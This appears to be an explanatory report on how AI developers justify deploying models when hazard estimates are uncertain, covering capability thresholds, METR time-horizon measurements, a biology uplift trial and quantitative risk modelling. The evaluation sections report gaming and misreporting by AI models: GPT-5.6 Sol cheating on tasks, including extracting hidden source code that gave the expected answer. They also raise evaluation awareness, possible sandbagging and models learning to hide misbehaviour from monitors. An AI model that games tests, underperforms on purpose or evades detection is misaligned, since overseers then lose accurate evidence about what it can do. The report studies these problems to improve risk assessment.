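# How developers justify deploying AI systems when hazard estimates carry large uncertainty

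## What a developer has to justify

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its developer largely decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, kept its models in use while rating one catastrophic risk from them as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The risk was that a moderately funded team that included experts would use Claude to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

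The rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series explaining why the company continues to build and deploy its models. Anthropic rated the other three catastrophic risks it covered "very low" or "very low but not negligible", so the rating for novel weapons was the highest of the four, and it was also the most heavily hedged. The company still concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Whether anyone else should accept that conclusion depends on how Anthropic derived a rating of "low" from a set of tests, and on how wrong that rating could be.

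### From test to decision

Decisions of this kind follow a common sequence. The developer first tests the model by having it answer expert questions, carry out technical tasks, or help people through a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project. From the results, the developer forms a hazard estimate of how much harm the system could cause without safeguards, and how likely that harm is. It compares this estimate (or, more often, the test results themselves) with a threshold it set earlier. If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, check who gets access, and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to deploy the system with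 that much of it. If the answer is no, the developer adds more safeguards and reassesses the residual risk.

Most of what a developer has to justify is borrowed from risk management in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the stages those fields already use: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It also reports that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit these stages badly and may even undermine them.

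The weakest step in the justification is probably the inference from test results to the hazard estimate. A test score measures how a model performs on a set of tasks, but the hazard also depends on whether people want a weapon, have access to a laboratory, and would be caught. To infer the hazard from the score, a developer needs a threat model, which is an account of who would do what with the system and how harm would follow.

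An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. In the February case, Anthropic in effect relied on the first condition for novel weapons. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not give the kind of help that would matter (the evidence is discussed in a section below). Its strongest classifiers were aimed at known weapons, and it had not extended them to every use that a novel weapon might involve, because blocking those uses could also hold back much beneficial biology. Anthropic was also unsure whether any way of getting this risk down to "very low" would do society more good than harm. The argument therefore relied little on safeguards, so the residual risk was close to the hazard estimate, and an error in that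 estimate would affect the decision almost in full.

The people who make the decision mostly work for the developer. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to explicitly approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose regardless. The Decoder reported in 2025, when OpenAI revised its rules, that the company bases its approvals on two internal assessments, one of a model's capabilities and one of its safeguards.

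These decisions leave a paper trail in documents that are easy to mix up:

| Document | What it holds | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A developer's standing rules: its thresholds, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model crosses one | Once, with revisions |
| System card | The tests and safeguards of one model | With the model |
| Risk Report | Anthropic's assessment of the catastrophic risk from all its models and safeguards together | Every three to six months |
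| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Before the decision it supports |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework. OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and it now also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the legal requirements of California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than its system cards because they also cover models that only its own staff can use, and give the company's reasons for proceeding. Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way. Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each release, but it promises a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly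 more capable than those it has already analysed. It does not call any of these documents a safety case, but it recommends that the whole industry, at the higher thresholds, make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, which amounts to much the same thing.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm above which a developer or regulator does not accept the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the first full account of how these might work for AI, using examples from older industries. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable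 above one in 10,000 per plant and year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for an AI system might limit how many percentage points the system can add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said that a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. The definition doesn't include a probability or a number of deaths.

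People who might be harmed by a model care about its risk, and capability is only one factor in that risk. Koessler and colleagues list others, such as how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use a model, and how well society has prepared. Two equally capable models can pose quite different risks if one is open to everybody and the other only to vetted laboratories. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be much too strict or too lax, and nobody can tell which without a risk estimate.

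Developers use capability thresholds because they can test for capability. Risk is far harder to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from, the events that matter most are rare and extreme, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its everyday decisions mainly on it. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues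 would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

Half of this has happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also called them the most common type in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It gave ease of measurement as a reason, but acknowledged that they can miss how people use a system after release. Lawmakers have followed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk tiers defined by capabilities and makes risk estimates optional, and California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities.

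Developers have made less progress on the other half, deriving those thresholds from a stated limit on risk. Google DeepMind comes close to describing risk when it defines one of its thresholds by additional expected harm "at severe scale", but the definition doesn't include the likelihood of that harm. Anthropic has gone further than most by rating residual risk. But it rated the risk "low" without giving a probability, and it didn't say how much risk would be too much before weighing it against the benefits.

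Capability thresholds have become harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's change log that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for automating AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it would like. Under the policy at the time, crossing a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. Williams and Freund recount Anthropic's own reasoning that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Later in February, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause.

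The wording of a threshold can also change. In the February report, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a team make weapons that do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May to track the threat better. In the July text, the threshold is whether a model could replace the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapons need only have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. The new version requires a more capable model but covers less destructive weapons, so the same model could meet one version and not the other.

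### Kinds of uncertainty

"Substantial uncertainty" can mean several things, which need different remedies. Nuclear risk analysts have long divided uncertainty into three kinds, and these categories apply quite well to AI.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a risk calculation. Anthropic, for example, uses an AI model to watch for harmful actions by the models that write code inside the company. In an early pilot test, the monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic attacks. The rate against real attacks could be higher or much lower, so any calculation that uses the 91 per cent figure is uncertain too.

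Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the risk calculation (the "model" here, not the AI) has the right structure. Anthropic describes the novel-weapons threat as a sequence in which someone with resources tries to design such a weapon and succeeds, and the weapon is then used, on purpose or by accident. It considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. However, by making success more likely, AI help could also lead more groups to try. An analyst who included only AI's effect on the chance of success would then underestimate the risk, however carefully they estimated each number. Anthropic also conceded that the threat is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations", which puts in doubt the inference from evaluation scores to harm.

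Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the calculation leaves out routes to harm. Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to someone making a novel weapon. Its rating covered chemical and biological weapons together, but the evaluations behind it focused on biological ones. There may be no overlooked chemical route to harm, but those evaluations would not have revealed one.

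All three are gaps in knowledge, which differ from chance variation. If the monitor's true catch rate were exactly 91 per cent, a fresh batch of 187 attacks would still give a slightly different result, usually within about four percentage points. More attacks would narrow that spread, but even someone who knew the exact rate could not predict whether the next attack would get through. The error bar beside a test score usually covers only chance variation between batches, so a narrow one is no evidence that the test measures the right thing or that the threat model includes the right threats. The doubts Anthropic itself raised about novel weapons are mostly about structure and completeness, which are the hardest to express as a range around a number.

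### Four arguments for going ahead

A developer that cannot remove the uncertainty has to argue that going ahead is acceptable anyway. Four arguments recur, often in combination:

- The model is not capable enough to cause the harm, which was the core of Anthropic's case on novel weapons.
- The model might be capable enough, so the developer treats it as dangerous and relies on safeguards, an approach that begins with an admission like the one in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where the company said of its coming model Astra that it could not rule out such capabilities.
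- The model adds little to the risk that other available models and tools already pose, which developers call a low marginal risk.
- The benefits of developing and deploying the model outweigh the risk that remains.

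## Why capability and hazard estimates are so uncertain

All four arguments start from an estimate of what a model can do and what harm could follow. Some errors in that estimate make the model seem weaker than it is, others make it seem stronger, and more testing helps with only some of them.

### Too few hard tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the best-documented example. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, using the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it predicts that a system will succeed half the time. (This is not how long the system can work alone. On tasks they complete, AI systems are typically several times faster than people.) METR gives each system a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks,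 records which attempts succeed, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases.

Long time horizons are the hardest to estimate. In March 2026, METR's set had about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and none was longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). The set has plenty of tasks shorter and longer than two or three hours, so METR can fix the position of the curve for a model with a horizon in that range, but it has few tasks beyond 12 hours and has to extrapolate for models with horizons that long or longer.

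The curve is also shallow for long tasks, so small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the estimated time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 80 per cent success on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50 per cent on tasks of about 12 hours. On a curve through those two points, doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the success rate only to about 40 per cent. An error of ten percentage points on the long tasks could double or halve the horizon.

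METR calculates an interval by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times. When a few long tasks largely determine the estimate, each refit depends heavily on which of them were drawn. In the table below, the first row comes from METR's evaluation of an OpenAI coding model on an earlier task set, the next three from the data file, and the last is METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

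| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 | 11.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 6.5 |

METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the Mythos figure is only a floor.

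These intervals also leave some errors out. METR's March analysis found that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which its formula treats as almost impossible. To accommodate those failures the fitted curve becomes shallower, and this pushes the 50 per cent horizon up. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A strictly better set of results had produced a lower score. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 per cent of the set, cut the estimate to just over 7 hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning research problems. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.)

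Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where it has no successful human attempt, it uses researchers' guesses, and it estimates that 80 per cent of these fall within a factor of four. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the leading models by around 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Partly for this reason, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

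By contrast, an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and that a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, so the estimated growth rate is much more robust than the estimated horizons. That is reassuring for forecasters, but developers need the horizon itself to compare a model with a threshold.

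Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

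### Results that testers can score in several ways

In June 2026, METR ran the same tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

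METR normally marks attempts in which the model cheats as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) describes as nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gives an estimate of about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

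None of these treatments is obviously right. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can hide an ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while marking it as a success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that last interval, more than five years of full-time work, is extrapolated from tasks of 30 hours or less.

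METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, with little support from the time horizon.

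### Small human trials

A more direct way to estimate uplift is to give people a task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

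The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show whether the models helped or by how much. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the other group, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

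Other results lean towards some uplift. People with AI were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55, just short of statistical significance). Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, because low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a pre-planned result. It also doesn't demonstrate danger. The interval's upper end is more than three times its lower end, and any risk calculation that uses the interval includes that uncertainty.

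The trial also tested models that newer ones had replaced by the time the results came out in February 2026. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

### Events too rare to observe

Even a perfect record in testing leaves room for a failure rate that would matter. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

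(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Testing alone can't show that an aircraft meets the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

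A developer can easily run 30,000 automated prompts, but they count as 30,000 trials only if they are independent. If most are variations on a few dozen ideas, the effective number is far smaller. METR's evaluations have the same limitation. Each involves about 1,000 runs, but these are six attempts at each task, and many of the tasks resemble one another, so METR resamples whole families of tasks when it calculates its confidence intervals. The trials also have to resemble the use that worries the developer. Human trials cannot realistically include thousands of participants, since one with only 153 novices took eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

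### Weak elicitation

A successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed one may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt, tools or time limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to them, so weak elicitation makes capability estimates too low.

METR's routine is an example of reasonable elicitation. Its staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software it will act through, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the larger test set and check whether the model was allowed enough tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, but a determined group could spend far longer on a single task.

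Nobody knows how much ability remains hidden after such an effort, but the test setup can clearly affect the estimate. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and its evaluation infrastructure in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Because METR changed both at once, the figures don't isolate the effect of the infrastructure, and some of the change is due to the new tasks.

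The right amount of elicitation also depends on who the developer is worried about. In the biology trial, the novices had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although the models could have analysed pictures of their cells. The novices also struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models. Their results probably understate what practised users could achieve. But expert testers who get the best answers from a model will overstate how much it helps a beginner, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

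### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the hazard look smaller than it is.

Signs of evaluation awareness seem to be increasing. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on a later OpenAI system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He also reports slightly lower scores on some biology tests and raises possible sandbagging as a concern. A small drop could have more ordinary causes, and counting signs of awareness doesn't show how much awareness changed the scores, if at all. Unlike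 the other errors discussed here, this one lacks even a rough estimate of its size.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate its evidence, partly on the grounds that the model had limited reliability on complex tasks. That argument was fair at the time, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Good behaviour in tests can be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks the usual pre-release tests can't settle whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

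### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. After that, a perfect score gives only a minimum for a model's ability, and two models with very different abilities can score the same. A developer that treats a perfect score as the limit of a model's ability will underestimate the model.

Even partial saturation of a task set makes a capability estimate less precise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test of the tasks OpenAI's model can do without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the task set, so its estimated time horizon ranged from 8 minutes to 1 hour.

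Harder tests are a partial remedy. Anthropic said in February that it hoped to develop new ones for automated research as the current ones saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations from METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. With these additions, the scale can again measure some further gains in capability. But the human times for the much longer tasks are estimates, and whether an evaluation is useful is a matter of opinion, so harder tests can bring back the earlier problems of noisy times and disputable scores.

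### Stand-ins for the real task

Developers cannot ethically test whether a model helps people to make a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks. Hong and colleagues had participants produce a virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. They simplified some of the work, supplied the laboratory and materials, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole project. The proxy is easier than the real task, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for the real task. It is much less clear whether the uplift is also higher, because AI might help more with the parts that the trial left out, such as planning and buying supplies, or it might help less.

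Software offers a better check because researchers can compare proxies with real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and vaguer goals. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that testers' preference for automatically scored tasks has badly inflated estimates of what AI can do in real research.

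OpenAI's internal figures give his argument some support. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that by October its agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention. Eight months earlier, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on 12-hour tasks at 50 per cent. The two measures aren't equivalent, because OpenAI counts work that needs no human help, and its tasks assume knowledge of the company's projects. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to only 25 per cent for writing software to run and serve models. A single average would hide that difference, which matters if the threat depends on one skill.

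METR's November report on Anthropic shows how an evaluator might allow for uncertainty in capability estimates. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the true figure at about 2 but thought it could be from 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement.

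### Which way the errors push

These errors come from different sources, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A developer arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous should worry most about the errors that lower its estimate, and some of those are the hardest to reduce by repeating the same tests.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Does more testing help? |
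|---|---|---|
| Too few hard tasks | Either way; most of METR's corrections lowered recent 50% horizons | Yes, if testers add long tasks and time more people on them |
| Ambiguous scoring | Down if cheating counts as failure, up if it counts as success | More runs don't help, but closing loopholes does |
| Small human trials | Either way | Yes, with many more participants, though models change meanwhile |
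| No failures in a small sample | Down, if the developer reads "none seen" as "none" | Yes, in proportion to the number of independent trials |
| Weak elicitation | Down for skilled users | Partly, but nobody can tell how much ability is still hidden |
| Evaluation awareness | Down, by an unknown amount | Not with more of the same tests |
| Saturated tests | Down, if the developer treats the highest possible score as the model's limit | Only with harder tests |
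| Proxy tasks | Up for software work; unclear for weapons uplift | Only with evidence from real use, which developers can't safely collect for weapons |

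## Risk calculations, sensitivity analysis and safety margins

To turn a time horizon or an uplift ratio into a hazard estimate, a developer has to put numbers into its threat model and calculate the result. Every error described above enters that calculation, which reduces some errors and amplifies others, and a developer can't tell which without doing the arithmetic.

### From test score to expected harm

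Analysts start with a scenario that specifies the kind of attacker, the method and the kind of target. They estimate how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much harm a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected harm per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has analysts do this twice, once for attackers without useful AI and once for attackers with a model that reaches a given benchmark score. They then subtract the first result from the second to get the harm the model adds.

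In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has four inputs: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step works. The figures for a world without AI came from sources such as security companies, law enforcement and case studies.

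No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal group's success rate, so experts have to estimate that link. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered a single scenario, in which moderately capable criminals attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. They imagined AI systems that could solve increasingly hard benchmark tasks, and estimated ten inputs at each of five levels, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their differences in a workshop and estimated again.

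Ranges like these are hard to produce, and some studies use a coarser format. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated each risk by spreading 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. This lets experts express uncertainty without giving a figure for the harm, but an analyst can't multiply a level such as "severe" by a number of attacks.

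Murray and colleagues combined the ransomware estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. The program turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions, picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual losses. Each draw uses a single expert because someone who is pessimistic about one input may well be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a draw would average out some of that pessimism and make the total look more certain than it is.

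The experts' answers varied widely, and much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. The disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. A minority of very large simulated losses skewed the combined distribution so much that its mean was higher than at least three quarters of the results.

The widths of the experts' ranges were also a poor guide to how far each expert stood from the others. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the experts followed this pattern, with 1 meaning perfectly, and found scores from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. (The group could of course be wrong and the outlier right.)

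There were too few human experts for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human reviewed the results. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare these simulated experts with humans, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and their estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'.

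In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected losses. In the other two it reduced them, partly because the simulated experts often gave a wide range with a long upper tail for the world without AI, and a narrower, more symmetrical range for the world with it. Cutting off the upper tail lowers the mean, so overconfidence made the risk look lower.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, so the figures are estimates of hazard before safeguards.

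### A small calculation with wide inputs

A much simpler calculation is enough to show how uncertainty carries through. Suppose a developer wants to know how many additional biological attacks per year its model would cause:

added events per year = attempts per year × chance of success without AI × (uplift − 1)

Here uplift is the factor by which the model multiplies the chance of success. The uplift values below come from the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. All other inputs are invented for illustration: 0.5 attempts per year worldwide, a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, and a limit of 0.005 added events per year, or one every 200 years.

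| Uplift | Added events per year | Against a limit of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end of the trial's interval) | −0.0013 | Passes |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 0.0020 | Passes |
| 2.62 (upper end) | 0.0081 | Fails |

The negative figure means that the model hinders attackers. With these inputs, the result crosses the limit at an uplift of 2, which is well inside the trial's interval. A developer that reported only the central figure would be claiming to pass comfortably when the evidence is also consistent with a clear failure.

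The calculation also treats the trial's estimate for a single laboratory task as if it applied to a whole weapons project. If a project needed three tasks in a row, and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the uplift for the project would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, and the added risk would be 0.0087. If the project instead depended on one step where the model was no help, its uplift could be close to 1, and a per-task figure isn't enough to determine which case applies.

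The formula also leaves out any extra attempts that AI help might encourage. If attempts rose from 0.5 to 0.6 a year and uplift stayed at 1.4, attacks would rise from 0.005 a year (0.5 × 1%) to 0.0084 (0.6 × 1.4%). The added risk would be 0.0034 attacks a year instead of 0.002, so a 20 per cent rise in attempts would increase the added risk by 70 per cent.

Developers spend most effort measuring uplift, but in this example the result depends more on how often a group that tried to make such a weapon would succeed without AI, which nobody knows. If the plausible range for that success rate is 0.1 to 10 per cent and uplift is fixed at 1.4, the added risk ranges from 0.0002 to 0.02, or from one twenty-fifth of the limit to four times the limit. A larger biology trial would not narrow the range of plausible success rates.

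### Which number to compare with the limit

Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure that the unaided chance of success lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and thinks that it is as likely to be above 1 per cent as below. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, is a natural way to represent a range that spans powers of ten. Its spread on the logarithmic scale is

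σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.4

and its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about 2.7. The median chance of success is 1 per cent, but the mean is about 2.7 per cent, because values of 5 or 10 per cent raise the mean far more than values of 0.2 or 0.1 per cent lower it. With uplift still at 1.4, the same beliefs give three different answers:

| Number compared with the limit | Added events per year | Against a limit of 0.005 |
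|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0020 | Passes |
| Mean | 0.0053 | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 0.0200 | Fails |

All three are accurate summaries of the same distribution, so a rule that the risk "must stay below 0.005" is incomplete unless it specifies which one to use.

The mean is the right choice for limiting the expected number of attacks and for comparing costs and benefits, but it depends heavily on the upper tail, where the evidence is thinnest. The median is more stable, but it would stay the same if every value above it became ten times worse, so it is a bad guide to rare catastrophes. The 95th percentile gives the most protection against error, but a harmless model can fail simply because nobody has studied the question. That may be acceptable if it gives the developer a reason to investigate.

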